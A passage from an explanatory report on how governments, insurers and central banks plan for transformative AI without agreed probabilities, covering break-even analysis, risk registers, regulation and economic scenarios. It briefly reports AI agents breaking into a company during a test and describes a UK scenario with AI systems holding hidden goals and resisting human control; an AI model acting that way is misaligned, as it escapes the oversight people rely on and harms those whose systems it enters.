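The conclusion is correct for these economists, since one kind of disagreement accounts for 16.1 percent of the spread and the other for 0.3 percent. But most of the spread, about five-sixths, comes from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

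The economists disagreed about the pace of AI more than the 0.3 percent might suggest. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they expect rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth. A 13-point difference in probability therefore changes the forecast by about 0.13 points. When they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a difference of 1.6 points.

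For someone who thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 18 percent, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by about 2 points. Few people who expect explosive growth took part in this survey, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider argument between them and economists.

The method also has a bias in favour of its conclusion. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one category, so it counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. The middle half of the economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. But their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so that disagreement would typically change a forecast by about 0.3 points, which is probably too little to reverse the result.

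Karger and colleagues add that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different machines, though the written explanations suggest this was a limited problem. Another reason for caution is that only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey.

### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence by how consistent and independent it is, rather than by how well it predicts a particular date. They give their highest rating to trends in computing power, investment in AI, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continued improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data. Specific dates and economic forecasts get the lowest rating.

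The high rating for computing power is easy to defend. The amount used to train the leading systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and outsiders can estimate it from chips and spending. But computing power is only an input to AI, and nobody knows how much is enough for AGI.

Investment is a weaker signal than its rating suggests. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, and about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom received about $500 million over a decade. Companies risking this much money presumably believe that AI will be valuable. But Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, so investment and predictions are not independent evidence. A company may also invest because it fears falling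 behind a rival, whatever it believes about AGI.

The ranking is a problem for planners because the strongest evidence is the least relevant to what they need to know. Computing power and investment show that companies will probably build more capable systems, but a budget office needs to know about wages and tax revenue. For those, it has only the economic forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues rate lowest.

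Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting for Sarma and colleagues' study, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They found and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors favoured any one conclusion, but acknowledge that different models may have the same blind spots. Their ranking is best read as a considered judgement, since it doesn't come from a repeatable calculation.

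Their table of what AI could do in early 2026 is now out of date on cybersecurity as well as mathematics. It described AI systems as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as METR reported the following month.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

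Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry began to use it as a timetable for planning. Gordon Moore, who made the observation, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep that pace.

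A prediction that AGI is near can attract money and talent, which may bring it nearer. A prediction that it is far away can discourage investment or make governments complacent. Sarma and colleagues think a shared timetable could help safety researchers and regulators prepare together. But people in AI companies and people who forecast AI often know one another, so they may make the same mistakes. Some also have money at stake, and on a prediction market with few traders, an investor in AI could move the price to make AGI look closer.

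Forecasts can also lead people to prevent what they predict, which makes them hard to grade. Suppose a defence ministry reads that AI will be able to break into most military networks by 2030, and spends heavily on securing its own. If no serious attack has succeeded by 2031, the forecast may have been wrong, or the extra security may have prevented one.

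## Where standard planning and regulatory tools fail

Premise 3 is that standard planning tools need probabilities. It is easier to check than the other two premises because governments publish instructions for many of these tools, and some of those instructions cover what to do when a probability is missing.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability and a money value for each outcome. Break-even analysis requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above a threshold, such as 5 percent for the earlier $1 billion measure against a $20 billion loss.

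Suppose a $100 billion measure would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss from AI, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. If the chance is p, the average loss prevented is

½ × p × $100 trillion = p × $50 trillion

The average loss the measure prevents equals its $100 billion cost when p is 0.2 percent. At 0.01 percent, the measure prevents an average loss of $5 billion, a twentieth of its cost. At 3 percent, it prevents $1.5 trillion, 15 times its cost.

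In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of near-extinction from AI was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If a measure would halve that risk and is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.2 percent, both groups could support it while still disagreeing about how large the risk is.

The calculation still relies on guesses. Nobody has tested a measure against a catastrophe that has never happened, so the assumption that the measure would halve the risk is as hard to defend as any probability. If the measure removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even chance would rise to 2 percent, with one group's estimate above it and the other's below.

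Timing has a similar effect. Analysts discount future losses, counting them for less than present ones. US agencies have long used yearly rates of 3 and 7 percent. If the $100 trillion loss were 30 years away, the break-even chance would be about 0.5 percent at the lower rate and 1.5 percent at the higher one. The superforecasters' estimate would then be below both.

Those two rates come from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's instructions for analysing US regulations. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the 2003 one. Robinson's *Guidance is not enough* dates the withdrawal to January 2025.

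Under the 2003 edition, agencies should formally analyse uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion. If the science is too uncertain, they can instead present separate scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. The edition also recommends break-even analysis, which it calls threshold analysis, for benefits that agencies can't quantify. A US regulator therefore does not need an agreed probability to analyse an AI rule. It may have more trouble with another part of Trump's order, which requires agencies to find ten existing regulations to remove for every new one.

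HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* requires British officials to do break-even analysis by calculating "switching values", the points at which the preferred option stops being good value. Officials may not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold. The Treasury describes estimating probabilities as "often challenging and subjective" and accepts that officials can't always do it robustly.

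Two of the Treasury's simpler methods are useless for assessing rare catastrophes. The central estimate is the most likely value, and the P90 is the value that 90 percent of outcomes do not exceed. If there is a 3 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss and otherwise no loss, both are zero. The Treasury warns that P90 values often miss rare disasters such as pandemics.

The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years. An official appraising an AI rule in 2026 would consider its effects only up to 2036, eleven years before the median date AI researchers gave for AGI. The Treasury will agree to longer periods for proposals with effects beyond 60 years, such as nuclear waste storage, so an AI regulator would have to argue for similar treatment.

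Transformative AI would also change the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate for the first 30 years at 1.5 percent plus expected growth in consumption per person. The Treasury assumes 2 percent growth, so the rate is 3.5 percent and £1,000 in ten years' time is worth £709 today. With 18 percent growth, the rate would be 19.5 percent and the £1,000 would be worth £168. The rate rises with growth because people will value an extra pound much less if they are several times richer. The same road or school would then appear to be a much worse investment.

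The 1.5 percent includes 1.0 percent for catastrophic risk, such as disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1 percent comes to nearly 10 percent. The Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) covers the discount rate. The guidance shows that a government can put a figure on loosely defined catastrophes when it needs one for everyday appraisals.

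A more basic problem is that officials using the Green Book must ignore changes in GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect it. This rule makes sense for a road bypass, but much less sense for a policy meant to keep AI from upending the economy. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) observes that transformational policies try to change the conditions on which forecasts depend, which makes their long-term value inherently uncertain.

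### Catastrophic tails

Anyone can use break-even analysis to justify any measure by imagining a large enough loss. Raising the possible loss from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion, for example, lowers the break-even chance from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an estimate of average loss can depend on how extreme a loss the analyst includes, even when the analyst isn't trying to win an argument. This happens when the chance of a loss falls too slowly as the loss grows, a pattern called a fat tail. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1 percent chance, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. Losses of $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion then each add $10 billion to the average, so the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger losses. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the three would add $10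 billion, $1 billion and $0.1 billion, and the analyst could safely ignore anything bigger.

Weitzman, writing about climate change, noted that scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and that uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks. The average harm is therefore infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. Weitzman did not recommend that. He put a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, but found that the answer then depended heavily on the limit.

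William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm is unlimited. He argued that people don't behave as if the harm were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death for minor conveniences. Robert Pindyck added that if the harm is limited, a thin tail can sometimes justify as much spending as a fat one. Pindyck and Ian Martin later pointed out that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't evaluate each in isolation, because paying to avoid one leaves less to spend on the others.

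These criticisms rule out the infinite answer, but the analysis still depends on the worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. Analysts know even less about the worst outcomes of AI than about those of warming. A planner can limit the problem by fixing the size of the loss before calculating the break-even chance, and by showing how the result changes if the loss is larger or smaller.

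### Risk registers

Many governments rank dangers on a grid by likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of one such classified assessment. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* describes how officials filled in an earlier grid. Government departments estimated a percentage likelihood for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts, they considered how vulnerable the targets were, whether anyone intended to attack them, and whether the attackers could succeed. They put the likelihood of cyber attacks at 5 to 25 percent.

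AI does not fit easily on such a grid. In February 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chronic risks are long-running problems, unlike acute events such as floods. The government examines 26 chronic risks in a separate *Chronic risks analysis*, so AI as a whole had no position of its own on the 2025 grid.

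The classification suits gradual effects such as job losses, but suits a sudden loss of control over a powerful system much less well. When an MP asked Jarvis whether the next register would include such scenarios, Jarvis did not say that it would, but replied that the science department's own AI risk register already covers them.

The government added seven risks to the national register in July 2026, including interference in elections and several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) links the update partly to AI, which is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. A register can therefore account for AI by raising the likelihood of risks it already lists. RAND takes a similar approach in its 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, written to meet a requirement from Congress. The report covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change,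 and treats AI largely as something that could amplify other risks. Analysts then don't need a single probability of "AI catastrophe", but they still have to estimate how much AI adds to each of the other risks.

Even if officials placed AI on the British grid, they would learn little from its position. In the 2023 edition, the highest impact category began at about 1,000 deaths, so it would include both a disaster that killed a few thousand people and human extinction. Likelihoods covered two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. The lowest likelihood category was anything below 0.2 percent, which happens to be the break-even chance for the $100 billion measure. An official who put AI in that category would have decided against the measure without comparing its costs and benefits.

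### Intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies have to write about events that have never happened. Their rules for this, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, link phrases about likelihood to percentages.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
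| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement in separate sentences, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might write that a rival is unlikely to have an AI system by 2030 that can break into most military networks. In the next sentence, she would say she has low confidence in this judgement because her agency has no source inside the rival's main laboratory.

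This works well when evidence is weak. A minister can see from it that better information may be worth paying for, as it was for the dam with the possibly cracked foundation. Analysts must also explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change their judgement.

The standard works less well when experts disagree widely or the danger is very unlikely. Estimates ranging from 1 to 90 percent span six of its seven phrases, and it has no phrase for anything below 1 percent. The analyst would have to call the AI experts' 3 percent "almost no chance". A busy minister could easily take that to mean zero, even though the $100 billion measure is worth 15 times its cost at 3 percent. For dangers this large, the analyst should give the number as well as the phrase.

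### Insurance

An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. If an accident happens once in 50 years on average and costs $50 million, the insurer must charge $1 million a year, plus enough to cover expenses and profit. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that insurers lack both figures for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. They also lack a complete list of what could go wrong, so their problem is closer to ignorance than to Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Drug regulators, by contrast, don't know whether a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to count cases.

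Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten and will hardly ever receive more than 20. If the claims would all come from a single fault in an AI model that every company uses, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The average is $100 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that AI failures may well be connected in this way, because so many products depend on a few underlying models.

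Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance to estimate losses that have no historical record. In 2024 the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time, the size of the bomb and the wind. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The teams would repeat the process regularly to leave fewer possible disasters that nobody had considered.

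In one mathematical model, using underwriters' judgments of hypothetical scenarios gives better estimates than relying only on past disasters. The model assumes, however, that underwriters can judge the scenarios reasonably well. An underwriter with no claims data may know no more than the scenario's author about how likely an AI-designed pathogen is, but she probably knows more about the cost of closing a city, which is one of the figures a break-even calculation needs. The exercise could therefore be useful to governments even if no insurer sold a policy based on it.

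Ordinary insurance is more likely to work for smaller accidents. Brian Jackson of RAND expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life because companies are adding unpredictable AI agents to already complicated systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Insurers will learn from claims how to price the frequent, less costly incidents, but unlike small asteroid impacts, those incidents may reveal little about a catastrophe.

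### Regulation

Regulators have to tell companies which harms to guard against. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Kolt and colleagues object that the definition largely leaves out how unpredictable AI is and how failures can spread from one system to another. They note that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to be too hard for AI for years, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than a quarter of them.

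The objection is only partly convincing. The Act's definition also refers to effects that can spread at scale through the chain of companies using a model, so the legislators did think about cascades. "Reasonably foreseeable" does not require a probability, and courts have long used similar wording to decide whether someone was negligent. The standard also becomes stricter as people publish warnings. A company would struggle to call loss of control unforeseeable when the British government lists it on a register. Neither this wording nor any list of duties could protect against a harm that nobody has imagined.

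The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Regulators can check this before any harm occurs, without having to predict it, but the test is already dated. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that many recent improvements came from work done after the main training run, or from giving models more computing power while they answer. A rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of these improvements.

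This is an example of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that control is slow and expensive. According to Xavier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma".

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence improves. Suppose a disease starts with ten cases and doubles every week, and health workers can trace the contacts of 100 patients. After three weeks there are 80 cases, and tracing can still contain the disease. If officials wait another week, they will know more about it, but there will be 160 cases, too many for tracing to contain.

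Epidemics are easier to plan for than AI in one respect, because officials know the threat is an infection and that keeping people apart will slow it. An early AI rule might target the wrong thing and, as Dean Ball fears, lock in the mistakes of those who wrote it. The comparison therefore supports early measures that would help against many kinds of failure, such as requiring companies to report incidents, much more strongly than it supports detailed technical rules.

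Kolt and colleagues want rules that regulators can revise as they learn, but such rules may also be easy to abolish. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies a lot of discretion, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is much harder to repeal. The European Commission can update parts of it, although Kolt and colleagues say it is unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a use of AI to the high-risk list or remove one.

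### Tools that work without a single number

Conventional insurance pricing does not work for AI catastrophes, because there are no past losses from which to calculate a premium. Central estimates and 90th-percentile (P90) values also fail, since they can be zero however large the possible disaster. A risk grid can include a guess about AI risk, but its categories are too broad to guide spending on a risk this large.

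Break-even analysis works with a range of probabilities if the planner states how large the loss would be, when it might come and how much of the risk the measure removes. Scenarios work without probabilities, and the US and British governments both accept them. Intelligence estimates can be used when evidence is poor if analysts add figures for chances below 5 percent. Regulators can act on things they can observe, such as computing power or reported incidents, as long as they regularly check that these still reflect the danger.

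Premise 3 is therefore true of some standard tools but not of planning in general. Break-even analysis still can't settle a decision when the range of probabilities includes the threshold. A planner who can say only that the chance of the $100 trillion loss is between 0.01 and 3 percent doesn't know whether to buy the $100 billion measure, and needs another rule for deciding.

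## How economic and civil planners include transformative AI

Budget offices have to publish projections on schedule, even if there is no agreed way to decide without probabilities. Economic and civil planners have mostly responded by including a small allowance for AI in the official forecast and studying larger effects in separate scenarios.

### How a baseline treats AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the economy first and then the budget. It estimates how many people will work, how much capital (machines, buildings and software) they will have, and how productively the economy will use both. Economists call this total factor productivity (TFP), and its growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. CBO then applies current tax and spending law to the projected economy and adds each year's deficit to the debt.

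CBO includes AI in this calculation through TFP. It adds 0.1 percentage points for AI to yearly TFP growth over the coming decade in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. CBO's long-term projections run for 30 years, but it has published no figure for AI after the first decade.

The budget rules matter as much as the growth rate. A new retiree's Social Security pension depends on her past wages, but after that it rises only with prices. Most income tax thresholds also rise only with prices, so people move into higher brackets as they get richer. In the 30-year projection, the spending that Congress sets each year, such as defence, research and transport, grows with inflation for ten years and then with GDP. If AI makes the economy grow faster, these rules shrink the government relative to the economy without a vote in Congress.

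### Four futures for the US budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses CBO's projections to estimate how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years. Elmendorf is a former director of CBO. The three economists don't assign probabilities to their scenarios and say that doing so would be "exceedingly difficult".

In CBO's baseline, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The scenarios add further AI effects to those CBO already includes.

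| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Effect on jobs | Debt in 2056, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136% |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | The top fifth of earners | None | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | The top fifth of earners | Unemployment 1 point higher, labour force participation 1 point lower | 126% |
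| Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | Unemployment 2 points higher, labour force participation 4 points lower | 126% |

In the rising-tide scenario, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years than in the baseline, and debt is 39 percentage points lower as a share of GDP. About 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and 2 come from higher tax revenue. The other 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, though higher interest rates offset some of that.

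Most of the improvement therefore depends on Congress letting discretionary spending, which it sets each year, grow more slowly than the economy. This spending would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Congress has rarely allowed such a decline. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. Dynan and colleagues conclude that the improvement may be partly illusory.

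Debt falls further in the second scenario because the top fifth of earners pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. In the third scenario, about 3 million people at any time are unemployed or outside the labour force because of AI. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Debt in the third scenario is the same as in the second only because the economists assume other workers make up the lost work, and they leave out the cost of extra benefits.

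The most useful result for a budget office comes from the fourth scenario, in which the economy ends up 35 percent larger than in the baseline, more than twice the gain in the other scenarios, yet debt is no lower than in the second and third. This is because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of it comes from new investments taxed at about 10 percent and half from existing assets and unusually high profits taxed at about 28 percent. That averages 19 percent, which they reduce to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

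If workers in the top fifth shared the extra income with owners of capital, the tax rate would be 25.9 percent, and debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below today's level. The two versions have the same growth, but their debt differs by 45 percent of GDP, a difference that a budget office would miss if it modeled only faster growth.

Dynan and colleagues also consider what Congress could do now. Waiting would let it aim policies at problems that have already appeared. But much of the debate about Chinese imports took place after the damage was entrenched, and in the fourth scenario the people gaining most from AI would also gain the political power to resist change. Congress could instead start small programmes that it can expand quickly, such as wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. A federal programme for workers displaced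 by trade used to cover half the gap for up to two years for people aged 50 and over, but it is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

A modest wage insurance scheme would be useful even if AI has little effect, since trade and other technologies will keep displacing workers. A universal basic income is harder to justify as a precaution because paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

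None of the four scenarios is transformative if that means tenfold growth. The fastest raises annual growth by roughly 1 percentage point, while tenfold growth would require an increase of about 16 points.

### A model that runs from tasks to wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers much faster change over a much shorter period. Its model estimates how AI would affect output, wages and unemployment by 2030 under three sets of assumptions, called modest, substantial and extreme change.

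The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and weights each by how much employers pay for it. In the substantial case, AI can affect 30 percent of this work by 2030, and people use it 40 percent of the time when they could. AI is therefore involved in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of all work. It makes that work about 36 percent cheaper, which is 0.45 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. Labour receives 60 percent of national income, so the gain in TFP is roughly

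0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent

The exact calculation gives 2.9 percent.

Output rises by more than the 2.9 percent gain in TFP because AI also attracts investment. AI replaces workers rather than helping them in three-quarters of the work it is used for, so companies need more computers and other capital. The return on capital ends up 4.6 percent above its usual level, and the model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return. The capital stock therefore grows by about 14 percent. Capital receives 40 percent of national income, so this growth adds about 5.5 percent to output. Adding the TFP gain gives 8.4 percent, close to the 8.3 percent in the full model.

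How much of this reaches workers depends on how quickly companies can build more capital. If companies could get as much capital as they wanted at the usual return, workers would receive the whole productivity gain, and the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. By 2030 capital is still scarce, so its owners take a large share of the gain and the average wage is only 1.9 percent higher. If capital were scarce enough, AI would lower the average wage even though it made the economy richer.

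Unemployment in the model depends on how easily people can change jobs. About 62 percent of workers are in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which are classed as cognitive. The model assumes no direct effect of AI on the tasks of other workers, such as builders and electricians. Companies need fewer cognitive workers for a given amount of output, while a richer economy needs more of the others. If cognitive wages fell at once, companies would keep more of those workers, but wages close only half of the gap to their new level in a year, so companies lay people off. A laid-off software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician, and that switch is harder in the more disruptive scenarios.

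| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that involves AI, weighted by pay | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the modest case, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial case, employment in cognitive jobs falls by about 4 percent. In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and those still in work earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. Workers in other jobs earn 34 percent more. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

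That growth rate is close to a tenfold acceleration. By 2030, the extreme scenario produces nearly the same gain in output as Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario does in 30 years. Readers could easily overlook this difference because both scenarios are labelled as the most disruptive case.

The 15 percent follows from what Korinek and colleagues assumed about how much work AI can do in 2030, how widely people use it and how much it saves. It is not evidence that AI will be so powerful, and they give the scenarios no probabilities.

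The model also leaves out research that improves AI itself and rapid progress in robotics, either of which could make growth faster. Partly because of the first omission, AI's contribution to research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, even in the extreme case. On the other hand, laid-off workers in the model don't cut their spending enough to put other people out of work, as they might in a real recession.

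Planners can't yet tell from economic statistics which of the three scenarios is closest to reality, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. AI has so far had only muted effects on the US labour market as a whole, which is consistent with both a modest scenario and the early years of an extreme one.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic, which sells AI, gains if customers and investors believe that AI will change the economy, so readers have reason to check the assumptions. One of them, the estimate that AI can affect 14 percent of work today, is based on how people use Claude, Anthropic's own product. The researchers also used Claude to help with research and writing, and state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

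But they list their assumptions, provide an online tool for changing them, and include a modest scenario close to economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known low estimate. A subtler risk is that readers will take the middle scenario as the most likely. A survey of 10,980 American adults may add to that impression, because the model gave results close to the substantial case when run with their median answers. But the survey measured public expectations, and most people have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

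### The IMF exercise

In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, held a two-day workshop on AI with researchers from the University of Virginia. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios covering the next five years. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

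Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and be able to do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than most economic forecasts imply. They wanted to prepare for events outside normal experience and to have participants discuss the consequences of AI instead of arguing about whether it would arrive.

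The scenarios differed in how quickly AI spread. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public opposition, job protection and lack of infrastructure slow adoption, and investors lose confidence in 2027 when profits disappoint. In "runaway diffusion", companies adopt AI rapidly with few restrictions, robots build more robots, and many businesses need few or no employees. Participants first discussed what would happen if governments changed nothing, then how governments might respond.

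Neither scenario came with a probability. Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume any single "baseline" future for AI, yet one of the two scenarios has that name. It could mislead finance ministries, which are used to treating a baseline as the expected path. In this scenario, AI can already do most jobs but few organisations are ready to let it.

The participants expected both scenarios to reduce tax revenue as wages became a smaller share of the economy, with the largest losses under runaway diffusion. Countries that buy AI services from abroad would lose the most, because much of the profit would go to companies elsewhere. Raising corporate taxes might recover only some of the loss, since companies can move. The participants preferred taxing individuals' income from capital more effectively and warned against simple "robot taxes". They also wanted benefits that governments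 could expand quickly and that did not require a work history.

More immediately, the participants wanted financial regulators to collect better data on who had lent to AI companies and data-centre builders, and to test whether those lenders could survive a fall in the companies' value. These companies have borrowed against profits they have not yet made, so a crash could spread to banks even if AI later fulfils its promise. Both measures are useful under almost any view of AI, including the view that it is overrated.

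The exercise produced no estimates of growth, unemployment or debt, so it can't show how large a new benefit or tax should be. It is more useful for finding weak points in existing institutions. Economists who know pensions or bank supervision can say what would fail first in those systems, and a model with two kinds of worker will not show those problems.

### The British government's scenarios

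The UK has gone furthest in giving civil servants a common set of AI futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, which the office hopes departments will use as a starting point for long-term planning.

The office made its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were important and hard to predict: AI's capability, access to it, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each factor had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or inconsistent, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

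For the 2026 set, the office rewrote all the scenarios and made AI's effect on jobs a separate, sixth factor. The earlier set had treated it as part of adoption, although a company can use a lot of AI without laying anyone off. Each factor now has a score from 1 to 5. The office also added a more optimistic scenario to better balance risks and opportunities.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Main consequences |
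|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth, job losses in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many countries have advanced AI, and so do criminals |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
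| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid growth, an arms race and AI systems that resist human control |

In Take-Off, AI systems have significant control over critical infrastructure and hidden goals that they picked up in training. The British government has therefore described a loss of control in some detail in a planning document, even though its 2025 risk register did not place AI as a whole on its grid.

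The scenarios assume no new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. Suppose a department plans a two-year course to retrain office workers as data analysts. Many of them might find work in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy AI could do much of an analyst's job before the first students graduate. The department might then choose shorter courses, or training for work that is harder to automate, such as care. It can decide this without knowing which scenario is more likely, provided the alternative does not cost much more or work much worse in Slow Burn.

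The office says departments across government used the earlier scenarios to test policies. It recommends the new ones for the same purpose, and for contingency planning and early warning of change. It expects policy teams to add the details that matter to their own work.

Estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the project's scope, but the office still had to decide which combinations were too implausible to keep. It also expects a few companies to go on dominating advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete. A department that reads the findings along with the scenarios will get a rough ranking by likelihood, whether or not the office intended one.

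The range is also narrower than the scores suggest, because even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. A department that wants to test its plans against a complete halt in AI progress has to write that scenario itself.

### What central banks have to watch

Central banks set interest rates partly by judging how far the economy is from its limits. One measure they use is unemployment, because employers who can't find staff tend to raise wages and then prices. The IMF's participants thought unemployment would become a poor guide if machines did much of the work. Prices would also be harder to interpret, since AI could make some things much cheaper while data centres pushed up the cost of electricity.

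The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, addressed similar questions in its 2024 annual economic report. It advised central banks to study AI's effects on the economy, use AI in their own work, and share data and expertise. It also noted that AI's first effect on inflation depends on whether households and companies anticipate the gains in productivity. If they don't, supply grows faster than demand and inflation falls. If they do, they expect to be richer and start spending before the extra goods exist, so inflation rises.

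### The interest-rate test

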